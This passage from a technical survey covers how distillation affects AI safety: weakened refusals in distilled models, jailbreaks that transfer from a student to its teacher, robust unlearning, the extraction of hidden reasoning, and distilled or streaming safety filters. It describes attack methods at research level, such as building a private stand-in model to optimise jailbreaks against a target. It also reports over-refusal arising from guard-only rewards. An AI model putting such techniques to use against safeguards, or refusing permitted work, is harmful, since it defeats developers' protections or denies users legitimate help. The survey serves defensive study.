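Gemma's result is the clearest. Its attack success rate more than quadrupled and averaged 19.7% across repeated training runs. Qwen's increase was smaller but also persisted across runs. Llama's increase could easily be due to chance, although Llama gave significantly fewer safe replies and more invalid ones.

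LoRA doesn't explain Gemma's decline, because training all of Gemma's weights still produced a rate of 19.8%. Attack success also rose by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points for three students with 12 to 14 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small students.

Some of Qwen's initial safety in Swahili came from its poor command of the language. Before distillation, 87% of its Swahili replies were invalid. Distillation reduced the share of invalid replies by about ten percentage points, and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. The student had become more fluent in Swahili but had never learned to refuse reliably in it. In Llama, by contrast, attack success in Swahili and Javanese fell by about three points.

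### Three proposed causes and a partial repair

Zhang and colleagues propose that borderline examples, flaws in the teacher and forgetting combined to make the students less safe.

The borderline examples are careful discussions of sensitive subjects. In some, the teacher, o1-mini, answers a question about controversial history without saying anything harmful. A student trained on such replies may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning the teacher's limits. A judge model classed 33.1% of the teacher's replies as borderline and 57.2% as simple refusals.

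The students could also have learned to comply from the teacher's mistakes, because the researchers didn't filter out its unsafe replies. If o1-mini failed on the training prompts as often as on the test prompts, about 870 of its 28,190 replies were unsafe. Copying these mistakes at the same rate wouldn't take Gemma to 21.6%, so this explanation works only if distillation amplified them.

Forgetting happens when training on a narrow task damages what a model learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues consider it the largest of the three causes and cite the fall in maths accuracy as evidence. Their repair experiment makes that evidence less convincing, because it shows that losing maths skills and losing refusals are evidently separable. When they trained the students on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, though maths accuracy stayed about as low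 as before.

The repair suggests that the content of the replies matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the borderline ones. Keeping only simple refusals removed about 43% of the training set, which probably included most of the teacher's unsafe replies. Removing only the unsafe replies, and separately removing an equal number at random, would help distinguish the explanations.

The repair also left Gemma at more than twice its original attack success rate. The main results include no test of over-refusal, so Llama and Qwen may have become safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind. Training on thousands of short refusals makes that quite likely.

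Self-distillation under attack, described earlier, avoids some of these problems by training a student on its own replies and including harmless prompts. Giving the student the teacher's probabilities isn't enough to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues cite a study, then under review, in which distillation from probabilities damaged safety more than distillation from text.

### Jailbreaks that transfer from student to teacher

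A student can also expose its teacher to attack. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts against 20 open-weight models, sampled ten replies to each, and used an automated judge to score how harmful and helpful each one was.

They also measured how similarly two models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations in each model. If $G_S$ and $G_T$ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

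$$m = \frac{|G_S \cap G_T|}{|G_S \cup G_T|}.$$

Jailbreaks that were strong against one model were more likely to work on another when the two models were similar. They also transferred well between some dissimilar models, but no highly similar pair had poor transfer.

To test whether they could deliberately increase transfer, the researchers distilled three models into students from other families. Each student learned from its teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, but from none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests or jailbreaks. The training set also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, which preserved the student's safety training.

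Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the neighbours the two models shared for each prompt rose from about 44 in 100 to 59. Jailbreaks that were strong against the student also became more effective against the teacher, both in the fixed collection and among new attacks that the researchers optimised against the student.

The student had therefore become a better stand-in for the teacher without seeing how it handled any harmful requests. The researchers conclude that similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer. The timing is consistent with this, but distillation also changes which jailbreaks count as strong against the student, which could affect the average. Training the same student on a different model's answers would show whether the increase depends on copying the target.

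An attacker with such a student can search for jailbreaks privately, with full access to its weights and unlimited attempts. The target's developer sees only the finished attack, which makes it less useful to review accounts for long series of failed attempts. A developer that releases a small open-weight student of its closed model may save attackers from having to make one. Angell and colleagues found that distilling within a model family barely changed similarity, and they note that a family's smaller models often come from distillation or share training data with the larger ones.

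These experiments used open-weight teachers without output filters, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each jailbreak was tried ten times against the teacher, and only the highest-scoring reply counted. The results show that distillation can improve an attacker's stand-in model, but they don't measure the success rate against a guarded commercial system.

Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers, partly because developers can update them separately. A student trained only on the model's answers contains no copy of the filter, so an attacker can't use it to test the whole attack in private. An activation probe might give less of this protection, because distillation makes the student's activations more like those the probe reads. The study did not test this.

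### Distilling an unlearned model

In the experiments so far, the student failed to copy something the developer wanted to keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used the same tendency to help remove capabilities the developer did not want. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Existing methods mostly suppress the capability, and a short period of fine-tuning can bring it back. Researchers call this a relearning attack, and it requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

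The researchers first trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean, aiming to then remove its Korean ability. For comparison, they trained an ideal model on the English text alone. In a second setting, they aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

They then trained two students to match the ideal model's outputs, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the outputs almost perfectly, but the student with the original weights quickly relearned the unwanted skill, while the student with random weights relearned it about as slowly as the ideal model. The original weights must have retained something useful for Korean that ordinary tests of the outputs didn't reveal.

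A developer who had the ideal model wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so the researchers replaced it with models that had gone through one of three standard unlearning methods. Distilling these models into students with random weights also slowed relearning, sometimes almost to the rate of a model trained without the unwanted data. The benefit was smaller when the teacher had unlearned badly. In arithmetic, one method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

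### Unlearn, add noise, distil

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues developed a less demanding method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them all.

First, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to get a suppressed model with weights $\theta_s$. This model becomes the teacher. Next, the developer makes a student by shrinking those weights and adding random noise $N$:

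$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N.$$

Finally, the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on general training text until it recovers the wanted skills. In the main experiments, training stopped once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on those skills, or after one pass through the data.

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1 and controls how much of the old model is kept. At $\alpha=0$ the student is identical to the teacher. The comparisons with other methods included a setting of $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, which keeps 40% of each weight's old value and adds a little noise. The noise scale $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$, and even shrinking the weights without noise could work.

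Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more training. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation used, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough for a noticeable improvement. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. After 500 steps of relearning, UNDO's students had recovered less of the unwanted skill than models protected by two other methods designed to resist relearning.

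At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This is still far more computation than ordinary unlearning uses, and it is in addition to the computation used to train the original model. A developer who already plans to distil the model needs little extra computation, because the only added step is unlearning before distillation.

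The evidence is weaker for a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between safety and general knowledge. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, using text equal to only 0.015% of the original training corpus. A developer with more computing power might do better, but these experiments don't establish that.

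### Why removal can survive when refusal does not

A student with random weights starts without any skills, and it can learn to write Korean only from useful predictions about Korean text. A teacher that has unlearned Korean doesn't provide them, so the student still lacks the skill even if the distillation data includes Korean text, as the developer intends.

A distilled model also won't learn to refuse unless its training teaches it to. Incomplete copying is therefore useful for leaving out a capability but harmful when developers want to keep a safeguard.

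The result also depends on the student's starting weights. The students in the multilingual study were trained chatbots that already had whatever knowledge they needed for a harmful reply. If distillation weakened their refusals, they could use that knowledge in their replies. Distilling an unlearned teacher into an existing open-weight chatbot may likewise achieve little, because the chatbot may have already learned the skill that was removed from the teacher.

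Distillation after unlearning removes the attacker's head start, but someone with the weights and suitable data can still teach the model the skill again. Even the ideal model, which had never seen Korean, could learn it from enough Korean text.

A developer also cannot remove every capability that someone might misuse. English and Korean are fairly easy to separate, but writing a phishing email requires the same skills as writing an ordinary email from a bank, so removing those skills would ruin the model for harmless work. In such cases, the developer still needs a model that refuses harmful requests and a filter that checks its replies.

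### When outsiders distil the model

Outsiders can also train a student on a commercial model's replies without the developer's permission. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this from authorised distillation. It is concerned that the student may gain the model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

An output filter is especially easy to lose in distillation because it affects the student's training only by removing some replies. When the filter blocks a harmful reply, the outsider loses one training example but can still collect millions of harmless ones, which can teach skills with harmful uses. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) gives the example of a student that learns from ordinary coding and defensive security work and can then apply the same skills to cyberattacks.

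The companies describe these efforts as very large. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers. OpenAI linked a campaign in July 2026 to people associated with one of the three, Moonshot AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users but gives no figure for how many succeeded. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

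These attributions come from competitors of the accused companies. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects that distillation is standard in the industry and that using closed models for it has long been a grey area. That dispute is about permission, but a student model can lack safeguards whether or not its developer was allowed to train on the teacher's replies.

### Protecting hidden reasoning

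OpenAI focuses on protecting the steps a model writes while working towards an answer. Users normally see only a summary, because the full reasoning may help train another model.

OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports on an internal study in which OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on coding and defensive security tasks. The first copy was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the second only on what a user would see. The first usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the most computation tested, and with less computation the second did better. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow an outsider, but it doesn't prevent useful distillation from visible answers.

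OpenAI also tested whether automated attackers could recover the hidden reasoning. The attacks were adaptive, and the results combine six attacker models:

| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The figures are average attack success rates that OpenAI measured and reported itself. The updated system resembles a hybrid defence. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI used adversarial training to teach the model to refuse extraction attempts, and added classifiers to its inputs and outputs. It also restricted the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations. If a user edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it.

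The comparison changes the model and its safeguards together, so it can't show what each contributed. The restrictions on reuse may explain much of the fall in attack success for earlier requests, since they block a route that some attackers had used. They should matter less for the current request, where success fell about 25-fold instead of 270-fold.

A low attack success rate is more useful against distillation than against jailbreaks, because one harmful answer may satisfy a jailbreaker but a distiller needs thousands of examples. If each successful attack yields one reasoning trace, collecting 10,000 traces takes about 18,500 attacks at a 54% success rate and five million at 0.2%. The extra attacks give the developer many more chances to detect the accounts involved. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Its test doesn't measure how good a student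 model an outsider could still train from visible answers.

### Changing the visible answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested protections that alter the teacher model's answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher answered 10,000 prompts, one of nine protections changed the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from the changed versions. The table shows a selection of the results. Its last column gives the relative fall in the teacher's own maths score, which measures the harm to ordinary users.

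| Protection | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's maths loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% |

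Removing the reasoning was the only protection that made a large difference, and it did so only in maths. Paraphrasing failed because a correct answer in different words still teaches the student how to answer. All the protections had little effect on code. Jiang suggests that a program contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn from it without an explanation.

Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's maths accuracy from 78.4% to 12.6%. Such a large fall is surprising because the protection acted on answers the teacher had already worked out. The procedure may have damaged or lost many final answers along with the reasoning. If so, the student's poor maths came partly from bad training data, and the test makes hiding reasoning alone look more effective than it is. OpenAI's models can reason privately and still give a complete answer, so hiding their reasoning needn't reduce accuracy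 for users in the same way.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher model samples words, making its reasoning traces less useful to a student while preserving the teacher's accuracy. In a talk on the paper, one of the researchers gave an example in which the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. Some of the traces contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a school maths problem. He expected that outsiders could find ways around the method.

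Jiang's outsider was equally unsophisticated and used each answer unchanged. Someone more careful could check the maths and discard wrong answers, or train the student to reconstruct the missing steps. *The Distillation Game* tested students that adapt to the protection and found that they recovered substantially more maths ability than ordinary tests suggested. Jiang's small effects are therefore probably closer to the most these protections can achieve than to the least, although the altered answers might be harder for a student from a different model family to learn from.

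## Experiments on small and streaming filters

Checking every message with a large guard model takes a lot of computation, so developers also distil the model into smaller filters. The large model labels text, and a small classifier learns to reproduce the labels.

### Yes-or-no labels and probabilities

A guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard reads a conversation and a list of prohibited categories, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". The developer can keep only that word, which is a hard label, or record the probability the guard gave to "unsafe", which is a soft label. Let $q$ be the label and $p$ the student's own probability that the text is unsafe. The usual loss, and its gradient with respect to the student's raw score $z$, are

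$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - q.$$

Training therefore moves $p$ towards $q$. If the guard gives one message a probability of 0.55 and another 0.99, soft labels preserve the difference, while hard labels are 1 for both and push the student towards certainty about both.

This matters because developers often choose a filter's threshold after training, to keep false alarms low. A threshold of 0.9 works well only if the student ranks clear cases above borderline ones. Hard labels can teach this ranking indirectly. If the guard labels 55 of 100 similar messages unsafe, the student's best prediction for each is 0.55. But this takes more examples than soft labels do, and it fails when the guard gives all the similar messages the same label. Neither kind of label corrects the guard's mistakes. If the guard gives a disguised phishing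 request a 0.02 probability of being unsafe, the student learns to let it through.

### Llama Guard on ordinary processors

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to get a filter that runs without a graphics card. The guard took about eight hours to label roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The researchers sorted its verdicts into seven categories, such as self-harm and non-violent crime, and trained student models on these hard labels. The students read only prompts, so they would need training on responses before they could serve as output filters.

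The main measure is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of harmful cases that the filter flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table gives the average F1 over the seven categories. The times are medians on a six-core desktop processor.

| Model | Parameters | Time per prompt | F1, plain harmful prompts | F1, adversarial harmful prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
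|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | Not timed | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | Not timed | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 500 million | 128 ms | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 24 ms | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 8 ms | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.4 ms | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% |
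| Word-frequency model | – | 1 ms | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

The time for Qwen belongs to a compressed version, whose F1 on plain prompts was only 0.467.

On adversarial prompts, DistilBERT and MiniLM did about as well as both versions of Llama Guard; the differences were within sampling error. On plainly worded harmful prompts, Qwen, DistilBERT and MiniLM scored 0.05 to 0.06 below the teacher. Among the students, the word-frequency model came closest to the teacher on these prompts, but it also flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms can't lower a model's score. DistilBERT did well on adversarial prompts, but its false-alarm rate was more than twice the teacher's. All the models used a threshold of 0.5, so it is unclear whether DistilBERT would still match the teacher if both flagged the same share of harmless prompts.

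Deciding whether to block is easier than choosing the right category. When a flag in any category counted, the teacher caught 73.6% of the 5,761 harmful prompts, Qwen 70.8% and DistilBERT 77.1%. Qwen flagged 23 of the 600 harmless prompts and the teacher 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so false-alarm rates on everyday traffic should be lower. But 600 prompts are too few to measure the low rates a large service needs. Even a filter that flagged none of them could plausibly have a true rate of 0.5%, ten times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's system flagged.

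Matching the teacher on adversarial prompts also doesn't show that the students can resist jailbreaks. The prompts came from ALERT, a fixed public collection, and nobody adapted them in response to the students' verdicts. The project excluded jailbreak detection from its scope and used only the plainly worded part of WildJailbreak, a training collection that also contains jailbreaks.

Giving extra weight to rare categories was the only part of the training that clearly mattered. The teacher had labelled about 68% of the prompts safe, so a student could reach a low loss by rarely flagging anything, just as a distilled chatbot can without learning to refuse. When the researchers trained TextCNN without the extra weight, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 49% to 26%.

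The teacher and the students each caught only about 14% of harmful advice, a category that includes dangerous medical and legal guidance. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined, because models of every size fail on it. That may be right, but the students learned from the teacher's labels, so they would probably share its failures even if the category were clear.

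### Qwen3Guard's two heads

Llama Guard reads complete text, but *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming guard, which scores a response while another model is still writing it. The guard is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers, called heads, added to its final layer. One head scores the user's prompt once, at its last token, and the other scores the response after every token. The guard keeps its earlier computations, so each new token requires only one more step, whereas an ordinary guard would have to reread the whole response at each check. To limit false alarms, the system flags a response only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe.

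Judging partial text reduces accuracy somewhat. On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter version that reads complete text had an average F1 of 0.839, compared with 0.811 for the streaming version.

Qwen3Guard is partly a product of distillation. Several larger Qwen models voted on labels for its training data, which contained over 1.19 million examples. The researchers then used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to help correct labelling errors. This correction raised a 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 by 0.005 to 0.011, so it accounts for little of the guard's accuracy.

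The labels include a middle category, "controversial", which keeps some of the information that yes-or-no labels lose. To find such cases, the researchers trained one strict model and one lenient model, and looked for text on which the two models disagreed. An operator can block controversial text or let it through.

This choice complicates comparisons with other guards. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a reported average F1 of 0.881 on English prompts, higher than any older guard tested. But that average takes the better of the strict and lenient settings on each dataset, while the older guards had only one setting. With the strict setting throughout, the average falls to 0.847, below the 0.858 and 0.870 of two older guards with 7 billion parameters. On responses, the choice makes little difference, and the strict average is 0.816, compared with 0.707 for Llama Guard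 3 8B.

### Where the harm begins

A streaming filter must learn to score every partial version of a response, even though the finished response can have a single label. Suppose a chatbot answers a phishing request with an email that begins "Here is a draft. Dear customer," and only later asks for a password. The same opening would suit a draft of a real bank email. If the developer labels every token of the phishing response unsafe, the filter learns to associate "Here is a draft" with unsafe responses and may interrupt harmless ones.

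Labelling only the last token causes a different problem, because training then does nothing to control the filter's scores on earlier tokens, and one false alarm at any of them is enough to stop a streamed response. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on responses that Qwen3-8B wrote to the public WildGuard prompts. A filter trained this way had an F1 of 0.843 when only its final verdict counted, but 0.509 when a flag at any token counted, as it would in a streaming system. With constraints added on its earlier scores, the same filter reached 0.833 in the streaming test.

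For Qwen3Guard, Zhao and colleagues looked for the token at which each response became unsafe. They cut the response off after each token and had several models continue it. A token became a candidate if the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete text classified at least 85% of the completed responses as unsafe or controversial. A large judge model then checked whether the partial response alone was already unsafe. This second check is necessary because models given a harmful request may continue even an innocent opening in a harmful way. The researchers labelled the first token to pass both checks, and everything after it, as unsafe and the rest of the response as safe.

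The researchers tested the filter on 813 harmful responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In nearly 86% of them, the filter's first flag fell within that sentence. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the filter detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

### Forecasting the rest of the response

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, don't look for a boundary at all. Their filter, StreamGuard, predicts how harmful the finished response is likely to be. For a prompt $x$ and a partial response $y_{\le t}$, the training target is

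$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t} + c_m\big),$$

where $c_m$ is one of $M$ sampled continuations and $O$ is a judge's harm score for the completed text. The researchers used 16 continuations, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. If 12 of the 16 turn out fully harmful and the rest harmless, the target is 0.75. This is a soft label for an unfinished response, and it can be high before anything harmful has appeared.

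They ran Qwen3Guard's released code on the same test responses, with the same rule requiring two flags in a row. A flag is on time if it comes before the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last column uses a separate set of harmless responses that contain alarming words.

| Filter | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
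| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |

The comparison at 8 billion parameters is close to like for like, and forecasting did slightly better without more false alarms. At the middle size, StreamGuard's earlier detection came with more false alarms. The two filters also have different base models and training data, so the forecasting target may not explain the whole difference. StreamGuard is also not independent of Qwen3Guard, the filter it is compared with, because an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored its training continuations.

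The test provides little evidence about responses that turn harmful late, because the opening sentence was already unsafe in 91% of the harmful responses. It also counts every early flag as on time, so a filter that immediately flagged every response would score 100%. The timing scores therefore need to be read alongside the false-alarm column.

A forecast depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful responses on time when one Llama model wrote all the continuations, compared with 85.9% when one Qwen model did. In a hybrid defence, the filter's forecasts may therefore not match what the protected model writes. A model trained to recover from a bad start may write "Sure, here is the email" and then refuse, while an ordinary model would probably go on to write the email. A filter trained on the ordinary model's continuations would overestimate the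 risk and might cut off the refusal.

### Reading the guarded model's internal states

StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard work from text, so each needs its own language model. Kelp, the filter by Li and colleagues, is a probe that reuses activations the guarded model has already computed, and it adds only 20 million parameters. With a 1,000-token prompt, it raised the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, an increase of about 0.42 milliseconds per token. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for text filters, though on a different setup.

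Kelp keeps a running memory of the evidence. At each token it computes a candidate memory $\hat{s}_t$ from the guarded model's internal state and blends it with the old memory $s_{t-1}$:

$$s'_t = (1-z_t)\,s_{t-1} + z_t\,\hat{s}_t.$$

The gate $z_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory is replaced by new evidence. A small step then extrapolates the latest change so the filter reacts sooner to rising risk.

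Like Anthropic's probe, Kelp learns from one label per response. Its training treats the first ten tokens as safe and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. In between, it penalises abrupt changes in the risk score and any decrease in it. This method needs no sampled continuations, but it imposes the same gradual rise from safe to harmful on every harmful response, including any that are harmful from the first word.

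The researchers built a benchmark, StreamGuardBench, from 268,000 responses that ten open-weight models wrote to prompts from four safety datasets. It is unrelated to StreamGuard. The table shows F1 on Qwen3-8B's responses to two of the prompt sets, where a response counts as flagged if the filter flags it at any token.

| Filter | WildGuard prompts | S-Eval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.833 | 0.925 |
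| RoBERTa, a small text classifier | 0.766 | 0.876 |
| ShieldGemma, a large guard | 0.635 | 0.655 |
| Llama Guard 3, a large guard | 0.560 | 0.455 |

The large gaps between Kelp and the two guards are poor evidence that reading internal states helps. Kelp was trained on this benchmark's labels, while the guards apparently ran as released, with their own definitions of harm and no training on partial responses. RoBERTa is the fairer comparison because it has to be trained before it can classify harm at all. Kelp scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher than RoBERTa.

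Kelp also did better when its training responses came from a model similar to the one it guarded. When it guarded Qwen3-8B, responses from Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as Qwen3-8B's own, while those from a Llama model worked noticeably worse. Adversarial training can change a model's writing drastically, as in the repetitive refusals after Distributional Adversarial Training. A developer who retrains the main model may therefore need to collect new responses to train the filter.

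### ADTGuard's changing labels

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) replaces Kelp's fixed pattern with labels that change during training. Its probe has about 15.6 million trainable parameters and selects which of the guarded model's layers to read for each token, because information about safety can appear at different depths.

In the first pass through the data, every token of a harmful response gets the label 1. The filter's scores should still be lower for ordinary openings, since the same words also begin harmless responses, whose tokens get the label 0. The next pass uses those scores to estimate where the harm begins. Let $c_t$ be the share of the total rise in risk that has occurred by token $t$. The new target is

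$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\,c_t,$$

where $\beta$ shrinks from one pass to the next. Suppose the previous scores for a five-token response were 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. A quarter of the rise has occurred by the third token and all of it by the fourth. With $\beta = 0.2$, the new targets are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 1.

This avoids both sampled continuations and a fixed position for the harm. But the filter learns from its own predictions, so if it reacts to the wrong word in one pass, the next set of targets can reinforce the error.

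The study's comparison is fairer than the one between Kelp and the released guards because Wei and colleagues retrained Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and another guard on the same training data as ADTGuard, and ran Kelp on the same base model. They report that ADTGuard matches or surpasses the best existing filters on five datasets, including two from StreamGuardBench. But they trained a separate detector for each dataset, so each had learned that dataset's style and definition of harm.

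F1 scores from different studies may not be comparable. The 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard scored 0.770 on the responses published with the WildGuard dataset, while Kelp scored 0.833 on new responses that Qwen3-8B generated from the dataset's prompts. F1 also depends on how common harmful text is. A filter that catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 if half of the responses are harmful, but 0.03 if one in a thousand is.

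### Benchmark scores and robustness

The scores above come from fixed collections of text that don't adapt to the filter, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3Guard may do worse against sophisticated, targeted attacks. High benchmark scores haven't been shown to mean robustness, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In the adaptive tests described earlier, Alotaibi and Ahmed got past filters that had done well against simpler tests, as did McKenzie and colleagues. A large guard model held up much better in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, but a small student trained on its labels might not.

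A developer could apply adversarial training to the guard itself. The inner search would look for harmful text that the current guard misses, and the outer step would train the guard to catch it. For an output filter, the search would also have to include the main model, because text that this model never writes poses no threat. Qwen3Guard's training data include contrasting pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard doesn't treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Such pairs make the data more varied but don't target the current guard's mistakes. DuoGuard, which Zhao and colleagues cite but don't include in their comparison, is closer to adversarial training because its developers used two-player reinforcement learning.

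Zhao and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard to train a chatbot, Qwen3-4B, on harmful prompts that included jailbreaks. When the reward depended only on whether Qwen3Guard classified a reply as safe, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, according to a separate judge model, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals gave 86.5% safe replies and a refusal rate of 5.3%. A second judge, the WildGuard model, classified 98.1% of replies as safe, so the measured share of unsafe replies depends heavily on the judge.

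Using one guard both to train the model and to filter its output risks both defences failing on the same replies, as described earlier, because the harmful replies the model still produces after training are more likely to be ones the guard misses. A test of the combined system would have to count how many of these replies the same guard blocks and how many a guard trained on other data blocks.

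## Experiments on image generators

A text-to-image generator produces a picture for every prompt, so it can't refuse in words as a chatbot does. Its text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A second network, the denoiser, then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. To stop the generator from drawing something, a developer has to train it to draw something else. Concept erasure, the image-generator counterpart of unlearning, aims to remove the ability to draw a given kind of content, such as nudity or one painter's style.

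All three layers of a hybrid defence take a different form in image generators. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring back an erased concept and trains the generator on them. The output filter is an image classifier, usually applied to the finished picture. Distillation usually reduces the number of denoising steps, for example from 50 to 4, without changing the model's size.

### Erasing a concept under attack

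At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise in the unfinished image $x_t$. Let $\epsilon_0(x_t \mid c)$ be the original model's prediction for the prompt $c$, and $\epsilon_0(x_t \mid \varnothing)$ its prediction for an empty prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image. Generators normally exaggerate this difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely, which researchers call guidance. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a widely used erasure method, reverses it. The new model learns to predict

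$$\epsilon_0(x_t \mid \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_0(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

when it receives the concept $c$, where $\eta$ sets the strength. If predictions were single numbers, with 3 for the empty prompt and 5 for "nudity", the new model would learn to predict 1 for "nudity" at $\eta=1$.

ESD trains on a name for the concept, and other prompts can still produce it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, responded with AdvUnlearn, an early method that combines erasure with adversarial training:

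$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \operatorname{mean}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde c) - \epsilon_0(x_t \mid \tilde c)\big\|^2, \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{c' \text{ near } c}\, \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c') - \epsilon_0(x_t \mid c)\big\|^2.$$

The expression on the right is the attacker's search for an altered prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model behave as the original did on the plain prompt. The trainer then erases the prompt this search finds, $c^*$. The term with weight $\gamma$ keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts $\tilde c$ close to the original model's.

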